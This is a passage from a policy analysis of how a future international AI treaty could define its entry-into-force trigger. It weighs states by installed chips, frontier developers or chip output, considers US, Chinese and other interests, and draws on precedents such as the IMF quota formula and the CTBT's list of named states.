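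The most specific commitment from Shenzhen came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, and neither has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

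The written record therefore consists of a dialogue, a channel for incidents and a planned military memorandum. None of them restricts chips, training runs or companies, so the two governments have had no reason to discuss when such restrictions should start. Their next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The United States

Trump's statement in Shenzhen suggests that his administration would rather have no binding global treaty. American officials had taken a similar position at a UN dialogue in July, arguing that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If other states pressed ahead anyway, Washington would probably want a quantity that let it block the treaty's entry into force. Installed chips and chip design would both let it do that,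 and training compute very probably would too.

The American government also has more experience than any other in counting computing power by country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that capped how many advanced chips a large middle tier of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that officials defined the caps in total processing performance, the Commerce Department's unit of chip capacity. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally rescinded most of the rules in November 2026.

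American law still uses the unit, which gives Chinese chips more weight than Epoch AI's does. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets about 15,800 points in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has no 8-bit mode gets the same 15,800, but Epoch AI's conversion would give it half an H100's weight. If American negotiators proposed their own unit, they would raise China's share slightly.

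The choice of attribution rule is more awkward for Washington. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control agency issued a rule on remote access to American chips, to stop Chinese companies getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS (2026)). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance (roughly 760 H100s) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

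American export controls now treat a chip in Kuala Lumpur as Chinese if a Chinese company rents it. A treaty that attributed chips to their users would do the same, but it would also add those rented chips to China's weight. American negotiators would therefore have some reason to prefer a treaty that attributes chips by location or ownership.

The other main piece of evidence is a draft State Department letter, described in ChinaTechNews.com's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The department had drafted it by August for the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. Some of them also belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, and they warned that membership could not coexist with rival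 initiatives. They did not name China, but the obvious target was WAICO, the AI organisation China launched in July. Only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both camps. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out, and it may never have been sent.

The draft is about supply chains rather than treaties, so it is weak evidence on entry into force. But it suggests that the US government sees AI diplomacy as building a coalition that excludes China, and weighting by installed chips would suit such a coalition well. At a 75% threshold, the United States would need only three more percentage points, which the members of Pax Silica, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, could probably supply.

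The United States would presumably argue for a strict definition of a developer. Every known frontier developer is American under California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If other governments insisted on a looser test, American negotiators could ask to weight companies by revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If only those eight companies were included, weighting by AI revenue would give China a share of about 9%, down from 33% in the July count.

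### China

China has the clearest reason to object to weighting states by installed chips. Its foreign ministry described China and the United States in May as "two leading AI powers", and a treaty annex that gave the United States 72% and China 10% would publicly contradict that. The gap is also wide between individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

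Beijing could also complain that the United States controls part of the count. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips. The remote-access rule now restricts what Chinese companies can rent abroad.

If China had to accept a count of chips, its negotiators would probably argue about units. Epoch AI measured the world's stock in H100-equivalents and found that China owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures in gigawatts, which raises the share to around 11% because Chinese companies use chips that need more electricity for the same work. When chips are assigned to countries by location, counting every chip equally raises China's share from about 10% to about 18%. Electrical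 power is a poor measure of what a country can compute, but a negotiator could argue that outsiders can check it more easily than the contents of a server.

China could increase its weight by disclosing more, but so far it has preferred not to. Federal Reserve staff who charted the world's AI clusters attributed the gaps in their Chinese figures partly to the "broader opacity" of data on China's computing infrastructure. That secrecy may have more to do with export controls and the military than with diplomacy, but a government that conceals its data centres would probably accept too low a share rather than let inspectors correct it. A count of developers avoids this problem because the companies advertise their models. On the July list, it would give China a third of the weight, and Beijing seems more likely to favour it than any of the other three quantities.

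China's position may also depend on when the treaty fixes its figures. Chinese commentators expect further American controls to push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that believed this would want the treaty to update its figures until the last ratification. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia without foreign memory. If that is right, China should want to freeze the figures early.

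China might object to any weighting. The agreement that set up WAICO commits the organization to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists several earlier Chinese proposals, beginning with the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Under that initiative, all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. A Chinese diplomat could easily use this principle to argue that every state's ratification should count equally.

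Beijing may not hold to it. Wong and Fedasiuk describe China's language of inclusiveness as a way to gain ground in developing countries, and say its engagement may be more performance than substance. China also ratified the Paris Agreement, which weighted states by emissions, and at the International Monetary Fund it has objected to the weight the quota formula gives it, but not to having a formula. Most importantly, a treaty that entered into force after, say, fifty ratifications from any states could bind Chinese developers while American ones carried on. China would find that risk much harder to accept in a treaty that caps its best companies than in an organisation that runs training courses.

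### Europe, data-centre hosts and chip producers

The European Union would have little weight under any of the quantities as the table counts them. Its most natural interest is in getting a treaty started, which fits its record. The EU was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Kyoto entered into force without the United States partly because European governments continued to support it. Weighting states by installed chips would make it impossible to start a treaty without the United States, since no coalition that excludes it could reach even 30%. European governments would probably want a lower threshold, a minimum number of states, or both. A minimum number would help them because the EU's 27 members could supply almost half of a requirement like the Paris Agreement's 55 states.

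A very high threshold would also help them. Suppose that China has refused to ratify a treaty that weights states by their chips. At 75%, the United States would need three more points, which any of several partners could supply. At 88%, the treaty could enter into force only if the other states that stayed out held no more than 2% between them, so any state or bloc with more than that would be indispensable. The European Union probably has more than 2%, but it might not welcome the position, because the United States and China would then press it equally hard.

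The Gulf states are the main example of countries that would carry more weight later than they do now. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, together over a third of the nearly 24 gigawatts in its list of large announcements outside the United States, China and Europe. It assumes that all countries outside those three will have around 11% of the world's computing capacity by the end of the decade. If the Gulf's share of that capacity matched its share of the announcements, it would have about 4% of the world total, enough to block entry into force only if the threshold were above 96%. Gulf governments would still gain from a late reference date and from a rule that counts chips where they are located. Much of the hardware will belong to American companies or serve foreign customers, so counting by owner or user would give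 the host countries far less weight. India, with 5 gigawatts announced, has a similar interest in a late date.

But hosts depend on American licences. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Indonesia and Singapore among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more chips. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore now need licences under the November rule, as do Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with an American headquarters or parent company. The rule therefore steers new data centres in those countries toward American owners, so the choice between location and ownership matters more to Malaysia than it did in October. None of these governments seems likely to fight the United States over a treaty formula while waiting for chips.

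Mid-sized countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment may well prefer that the treaty not count production, even though counting it would give them enormous weight. If the treaty counted memory, South Korea would be indispensable and would have to decide in public whether an agreement between the United States and China took effect. It would face pressure from both, since it belongs to Pax Silica but China was a large customer for its memory until American controls limited those sales. The Dutch government would be in the same position if the treaty counted EUV machines. Taiwan, by contrast, would probably want the weight, because having its output counted would be a kind of recognition, and Beijing would refuse it for the same reason.

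### States with almost no weight

Only 32 countries host the kind of data centre that advanced AI needs, according to Oxford researchers cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The other UN members, about 160 of them, would have almost no weight if weight depended on installed chips, and little more under the other quantities. Russia, a founding member of WAICO, would probably get very little weight under any of the four. It has a veto in the Security Council and is unlikely to welcome a system in which its signature counts for less than Malaysia's.

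These states will probably ask for a minimum number of ratifications, like those in the Paris Agreement and the Kyoto Protocol. If the minimum were 55, at least 23 countries without such data centres would have to join. The treaty would therefore need some of these states, but they would have little power to block it, because 139 of the 193 UN members would have to stay out to keep the total below 55. The 29 countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement in July could block the treaty only if it required more than 164 ratifications, and a treaty that needed so many might never enter into force.

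Most other states will probably care more about what they get for joining than about their weight in the formula. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years (Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). The United States offers Pax Silica members access to shared investment opportunities. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "being left behind in the AI race". A formula that gave those countries zero weight would make that claim easier to believe.

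### Would either power refuse a treaty over its trigger?

China's case against installed chips is the stronger of the two. An American coalition could bring the treaty into force without China. If the treaty barred members from selling AI chips to non-members, as the If Anyone Builds It draft does, American export controls would become an international obligation for every member. Chinese officials already describe American policy as an attempt to exclude them, and they could quote the draft letter to support that claim. American licences would also have helped to set each state's share. No Chinese government would want to negotiate on those terms unless the threshold was above about 90%.

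The first American objection to counting developers is that two Chinese companies gave China a third of the weight in July, although the country had a tenth of the chips. One of them, Z.ai, cleared the cutoff by a single point. Beijing could easily protect its veto by keeping a company in business or splitting one in two. A treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, and opponents would say that the Chinese Communist Party could decide when the treaty took effect. They would have a legal point too, because under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose while waiting for it to enter into force, unless the wait becomes unduly long. The United States never joined that convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If it ratified first, it might have to hold back its developers somewhat while China, having neither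 signed nor ratified, had no such obligation.

One reply to both cases is that governments accept or refuse a treaty mainly for what it makes them do. In Shenzhen, Trump objected to global rules that might constrain AI, and no choice of quantity would have met that objection. The optional annexes to MARPOL, the shipping treaty, all had the same trigger for entry into force, but one took nearly fifteen years longer than another to enter into force because governments liked its contents less. A nervous government can also protect itself under any formula by delaying its ratification until its rival is ready. The United States and China did something like this in September 2016, when they joined the Paris Agreement on the same day.

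The reply is convincing about the two powers' decision to ratify. If both wanted a cap on training runs, either would be very unlikely to give it up because the annex counted chips instead of companies. The reply also answers much of China's complaint, because the main threat to China is the refusal to sell chips to non-members. Without that clause, a treaty that entered into force early among American allies would do China very little harm.

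But governments do care about status for its own sake, as Liberia showed when it went to the International Court of Justice over a committee seat. The trigger could also matter a great deal before both powers are willing to join, when one of them wants to go ahead with its friends. If states were weighted by installed chips, the United States and its friends could bring the treaty into force without China at any threshold up to about 90%. Beijing would read such a threshold as a plan to proceed without it, whatever else the treaty contained.

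## Would several quantities, or a list of named states, work better?

Drafters can require ratifiers to meet thresholds for several quantities at once, average several shares into an index, or use a quantity once to choose which states the treaty will name. Earlier negotiators tried all three, with very uneven results.

### Separate thresholds

The Hong Kong Convention sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships. It needed both the countries that register ships and those that scrap them, because a country that registers ships, such as Liberia, can tell owners which scrapyards to use but can't make a yard in Bangladesh safer. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* gives three conditions for entry into force: at least 15 states had to join, they had to have at least 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, and they had to be able to recycle ships equal to at least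 3% of their combined fleets each year. At 3% a year, yards would take about 33 years to scrap a whole fleet, which is not far from the working life of a ship.

Bangladesh and Liberia met the remaining conditions for entry into force when they joined on the same day in June 2023, with Liberia adding tonnage and Bangladesh adding scrapyards. According to the ship inspection company Bureau Veritas, the totals that day were 22 states, 45.81% of tonnage and 3.31% for recycling. The convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* says the 24 parties now include four major recycling countries (Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Türkiye). With a tonnage threshold alone, the treaty could have entered into force with a few big ship registers and hardly any scrapyards.

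The recycling condition is flawed because it compares the ratifiers' annual recycling volume with the size of their own fleets, so every flag state that joined made it harder to meet. Bureau Veritas gives the members' annual recycling volume as 23.8 million gross tons, which implies a combined fleet of about 720 million. If another register with 10% of the world's tonnage and no scrapyards had joined that day, the ratio would have dropped from 3.31% to 2.7%, and the extra ratification would have made the treaty miss its condition. Drafters can avoid this by measuring every share against a world total.

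### Sixty percent of the chips and sixty percent of the output

An AI treaty that restricted both data centres and chip supply could borrow this structure and require, for example, ratification by states with 60% of installed accelerators and 60% of chip output. On Epoch AI's customs estimate, the United States has 72% of the accelerators, China about 10% and everyone else 18%. For output, the treaty could count AI logic chips by where they are made. *All-In on AI*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90%. The table splits the remaining 10% as in the earlier blockade example, with 5% for the United States, 3% for China and 2% for all others.

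| Coalition | Installed accelerators | Chip output | Does the treaty start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 5% | no |
| United States and China | 82% | 8% | no |
| United States and Taiwan | at least 72% | 95% | yes |
| Everyone except China | 90% | 97% | yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | 95% | no |
| Everyone except Taiwan | at least 82% | 10% | no |

A coalition passes if and only if it includes both the United States and Taiwan. The second threshold prevents the United States from bringing the treaty into force alone, as it could under a simple chip count at 60%. But China's ratification is still unnecessary, and the treaty depends on Taiwan, which can't ratify an ordinary UN treaty.

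The result hardly depends on how the treaty defines chip output, as long as it counts fabrication. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductor output in 2025 at nearly two thirds. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TSMC's share of contract chipmaking, which means making chips that other firms design. A state needs only 40% for a veto at this threshold, so Taiwan would have one on either figure, even if some of TSMC's production is abroad. New American factories would not soon change that. According to Stimson Center, the Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. If the United States buys 78% of the world's new AI chips, as it did in early 2026, plants meeting that target would make about 31% of them, and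 Taiwan would still have around 64%.

Counting a different production step would change which country, if any, the United States needs to bring the treaty into force. If the treaty counted chips by the country that designs them, the United States would pass both thresholds alone. If it counted high-bandwidth memory, the United States would probably need South Korea, and if it counted EUV machines, the United States would need the Netherlands. In all three cases, the treaty could enter into force without China.

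A general rule explains the pattern. Let aᵢ be state *i*'s share of accelerators and cᵢ its share of chip output, with thresholds Tₐ and T꜀. If every other state ratifies, the treaty still can't start without state *i* when

aᵢ > 1 − Tₐ  or  cᵢ > 1 − T꜀

Adding a threshold can therefore create new vetoes but can't remove old ones. If meeting either threshold were enough, a state could block the treaty only if it had a large enough share of both quantities. No state does when the thresholds are 60%, but the United States could again bring the treaty into force alone.

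### Counting in two groups

Commodity agreements suggest a way to bring China in. The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 gave exporting countries a thousand votes to share and importing countries another thousand. To enter into force, it needed ratification by governments with two thirds of the votes in each group. A country's weight therefore depended on its share of its own group. Finland drinks a lot of coffee per person but couldn't outvote Germany among the importers, and neither could reduce the weight of Brazil, an exporter.

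For AI, drafters could put any state with more than half of the world's accelerators in one group and all other states in another. The United States would be alone in the first group. The second group would have the remaining 28% of the world's chips, and China's 10% would make up 36% of that. If the treaty required 75% of the chips in each group, both the United States and China would have a veto. China would keep its veto even if its world share were only 7.5%, the low end of the estimates that include smuggled chips, because 7.5 is still 27% of 28.

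This fixes the worst weakness of weighting states by installed chips, which is that China has no veto, but the dividing line is hard to justify on technical grounds. A group designed to contain one country is close to a list of named states. Any bloc with more than 7% of the world's chips could also hold up the treaty, so the drafters would have to check which other blocs came near that figure.

The coffee agreement also allowed the governments that had ratified it to put it into force among themselves if it had not started by a deadline in September 2009. An AI treaty with several thresholds would need a similar provision. This would do little to reassure a state that wanted its rival inside before the treaty started, but it would bind only the governments that consented.

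### The seafarers' conventions

In 1946 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted a convention on wages, working hours and crew sizes at sea. To enter into force, it needed ratification by nine countries from a list of 23. Five of the nine had to have fleets of at least a million gross register tons each, and the ratifiers together needed 15 million. The ILO revised the text in 1949 and again in 1958, when it added Germany, Japan, Spain and the Soviet Union to the list, but kept the same kind of conditions.

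None of the three versions entered into force. No state ratified the 1946 convention, so it would have failed under any trigger. Five states ratified the 1949 version and eleven ratified the 1958 version. Most ILO conventions need only two ratifications, so both of these would have become binding under the usual rule, though the 1949 version would have bound only countries with few ships.

The conventions probably failed more because of their contents than because of their conditions for entry into force. Governments that disagreed over sailors' pay had little reason to ratify any version. The ILO replaced the conventions with one from 1996 that dropped wages from its title. It needed only five ratifications, three of them from states with at least a million gross tons, and it entered into force in 2002. Still, the combined conditions on the earlier conventions meant that support from eleven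 governments had no legal effect. The list was the more lasting obstacle, because a fixed tonnage gets easier to reach as the world fleet grows, while a requirement for nine of 27 named states does not.

### An index built from several shares

Averaging several quantities into one index creates fewer vetoes than setting a separate threshold for each. If chip output made up one third of the index, Taiwan's 90% share of output would give it only 30% of the total weight, too little to veto the treaty at a 60% threshold.

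The best-known precedent is the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its founding articles would enter into force when governments with 65% of the total quotas had signed and deposited their acceptances. A quota is a member's subscription to the Fund, and it also determines most of the member's votes. The formula behind the first quotas combined several economic measures:

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

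Y is national income, R is holdings of gold and dollars, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. The last bracket gives extra weight to countries whose exports are large compared with their income.

The coefficients were chosen to fit a ranking that had already been decided. *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Buira, 2024) quotes the recollections of Raymond Mikesell, the economist who devised the formula. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury asked Mikesell for a formula that would give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. White wanted the wartime allies at the top, in an order that the president and the secretary of state had already approved. Mikesell could choose the weights and admitted to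 "a certain amount of freedom" in the estimates.

When delegates at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference asked how Mikesell had arrived at the figures, he gave a rambling twenty-minute talk that left out the formula. "I tried to make the process appear as scientific as possible," he recalled, but the delegates could see that it was mostly political.

It still worked as a trigger. The final schedule of quotas totaled $8.8 billion, and the United States had $2.75 billion of that, or 31%. With a 65% threshold, a state needs more than 35% for a veto, so in principle the Fund could have started without its largest contributor. But the Soviet Union, with 14%, stayed out. By the formula from the Kyoto case, any state with more than about 21% then became indispensable, and only the United States had more than that. The articles entered into force on 27 December 1945, seventeen months after the conference.

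### What the weights do to an AI index

H100-equivalents can't be added to a number of companies, so an AI index would have to average shares. Let dᵢ be state *i*'s share of frontier developers. Then

sᵢ = w₁aᵢ + w₂dᵢ + w₃cᵢ

where the three weights add up to 1. The next table uses the chip shares from above and the July 2026 list of developers, on which the United States had 67% and China 33%. It assumes that Taiwan has 1% of the world's installed accelerators.

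| Weights (accelerators / developers / chip output) | United States | China | Taiwan | All others | Indispensable at T = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33% | 48% | 15% | 30% | 6% | United States and Taiwan |
| 50 / 40 / 10% | 63% | 19% | 10% | 9% | United States |
| 20 / 20 / 60% | 31% | 10% | 54% | 5% | United States and Taiwan |
| 10 / 80 / 10% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 2% | United States and China |

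In the first row, the United States ranks first, Taiwan second and China third. China overtakes Taiwan in the second row, and Taiwan comes first in the third. Each set of weights is defensible, since chips, developers and factories all matter to the risk, and no experiment could establish that developers deserve 40% of the weight rather than 80%.

A drafter who worked as Mikesell did would start from the last column. Suppose the United States and China must each have a veto at a 75% threshold, and chip output gets no weight because of Taiwan. China's share would then be 10% of w₁ plus 33% of w₂, which exceeds 25% only if developers get about two thirds of the weight or more. The drafter could write 30/70 into the annex and call it a balanced measure of AI capability. Other delegations would realize that the weights had been chosen to produce the vetoes as quickly as they did at Bretton Woods,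 although they might accept them anyway.

The advantage of an index is that it reduces the effect of a bad or unstable figure. China's share of frontier developers fell from 33% to zero between July and October 2026, but its total in an equally weighted index would have fallen by only 11 points. How the treaty counted chips would matter even less. If it used the share of AI compute that Chinese companies own, which Epoch AI puts at just over 5%, China's total would fall from 15% to 14%. If it counted every chip equally, as in the 18% figure reported by 何, the total would rise to 18%.

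However, the drafters have to agree on three sets of figures and bargain over the weight of each. Taiwan also remains a problem. With equal weights, the total would reach only 70% if every other state ratified, so a 75% threshold could not be met without Taiwan.

The IMF's later history shows that an index can stay in use after the reasons for it have gone. Buira explains that the Fund kept the original formula with some adjustments, later combined it with four others that weighted the same variables differently, and used discretion in choosing among them. In 1999 Belgium's quota was 52% larger than Brazil's, and the Netherlands' was larger than China's. When the Fund later raised China's quota, it made it exactly equal to Canada's.

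Governments also found more uses for the weights. The Fund's original articles required special majorities for decisions in nine areas, and two amendments raised the number to 53. An AI index might likewise start as a trigger for entry into force and later be used to weight votes on training limits, which would make it much harder to revise. Eighty years after the conference, the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that supports the Fund and the World Bank, described a dispute over realigning quotas. Some countries see a larger quota as a reward for the right sort of contribution, while others argue that countries denied one will lose interest in the institution.

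### The forty-four states of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear test explosions. It will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its second annex have ratified it, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

The annex presents its list as the result of a formula with three conditions. A state had to belong to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, and to have formally taken part in its 1996 session. The state also had to appear in one of two International Atomic Energy Agency publications, one listing countries with nuclear power reactors and the other listing countries with research reactors.

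According to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), several nuclear powers and some other states insisted that the treaty should not enter into force without all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and the three "threshold states", India, Israel and Pakistan. Other governments refused to accept a list that looked arbitrary or contained only those eight. A formula based on reactors satisfied both sides. FAS calls the formula's link to nuclear testing reasonable but indirect.

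The date was chosen just as deliberately, because the Conference had admitted new members, including Israel, on 17 June, and a cut-off one day earlier would have left Israel off the list. The requirement to have taken part in the 1996 session excluded Yugoslavia, whose seat was empty because governments disagreed over who had inherited it. Naming Yugoslavia might have implied recognition of the government in Belgrade.

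This last device would be useful for an AI treaty. If the formula named only states that had formally taken part in the negotiations, it would exclude Taiwan without mentioning its status. Taipei could still make a separate promise on chip production.

### Why the treaty is still waiting

The test-ban treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. In 2019, 36 of the 44 named states had ratified it, according to *Annex 2 States*, a page on the website of the Buddhist peace campaigner Daisaku Ikeda. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine ratifications missing, including those of every nuclear-armed state except Britain and France.

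CTBTO (2025), the organisation preparing for the treaty, published a draft declaration that September for a conference of governments. The draft records no tangible progress since 2023 on ratification by the nuclear-armed holdouts. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains that a majority of the ratifying states can call such a conference if the treaty has not entered into force three years after it opened for signature. But the conference can only look for ways to speed up ratification, and can't waive the requirement for a state that hasn't ratified.

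Naming a state that has not agreed to be named can lead it to oppose the whole treaty, as India did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 India told the other negotiators that it would not sign, and it objected to a clause that made entry into force depend on its ratification. It blocked the text in Geneva, so supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Many observers think that China is waiting for the United States, and Pakistan for India, although a trigger is supposed to end this kind of waiting.

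A longer list also makes entry into force less likely. If each of 44 governments had a 98% chance of ratifying, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41%. On the same assumptions, an AI treaty that named the 32 countries with advanced AI data centres would have about a 52% chance. Real decisions are not independent, but a long list still gives a veto to governments that nobody was thinking about. Colombia, Bangladesh and Zaire each had a veto over the test ban because they had research reactors.

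A weighted threshold might not have done better, though. If the treaty had weighted states by nuclear warheads, Britain and France's ratifications would have contributed only about 4% of the total. A plain count of, say, 60 states would have brought the treaty into force long ago, but without most of the countries that have nuclear weapons, and no trigger could have produced a test ban that bound them.

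The delay has also done less damage than a similar delay would in AI. Apart from North Korea, no country has carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. The draft declaration urges states to maintain their moratoria, although these lack the permanent legal force that the treaty would have. AI companies constantly train new models and earn money from them, so a similar voluntary pause is much less likely to last until a treaty enters into force.

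### Two named states

A much shorter list would name only the United States and China. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with those two. They expect a coalition that includes both to attract nearly all other states through its influence and by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where those fail.

A trigger that requires two named states to join needs no figures, so smuggled chips and disputed benchmarks can't affect whether the treaty enters into force. It also ensures that neither power is bound unless its rival joins. On current estimates, the two states have 82% of installed accelerators and all six developers on the July list. They have only about 8% of AI logic production, so the treaty could start without the countries that control the supply of new chips.

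A list that bluntly names two states may cause domestic political problems. The test-ban negotiators used a formula partly because some governments did not want an openly political list. Drafters could do the same here by naming every state that had at least 5% of the world's accelerators on a past date. That would include China on the customs estimate and, by a narrow margin, on the estimate by ownership. It would exclude every member of the European Union, since the whole bloc has less than 5%. Whether it would add a third country depends on how the remaining chips are spread among hosts such as Malaysia and the Gulf states. Because the list would be fixed before anyone ratified, later changes in the figures could not give a state a veto or take one away.

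The list could become obsolete, however. If India or the United Arab Emirates became a major AI power five years later, the treaty would still not require its ratification to enter into force.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model for a short list than the test ban does. It required ratification by three named states, all of which had supported it, and by any forty others. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. France and China already had nuclear weapons but were not on the list, so they could not block the treaty, and both joined in 1992. Test-ban negotiators in the 1990s, by contrast, named states that had already refused.

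An AI treaty could follow the earlier example by naming the United States and China and then requiring ratification by states with half of the accelerators located elsewhere. On the customs estimate, states other than those two have 18% of the world's accelerators, so the treaty would need states with another 9% and would start with about 91% of the world total. A third state or bloc could block it only if it had more than 9% of the world total, which is well above the European Union's share. China's veto would no longer depend on its disputed total, although accelerators smuggled through Malaysia could still inflate Malaysia's share of the rest.
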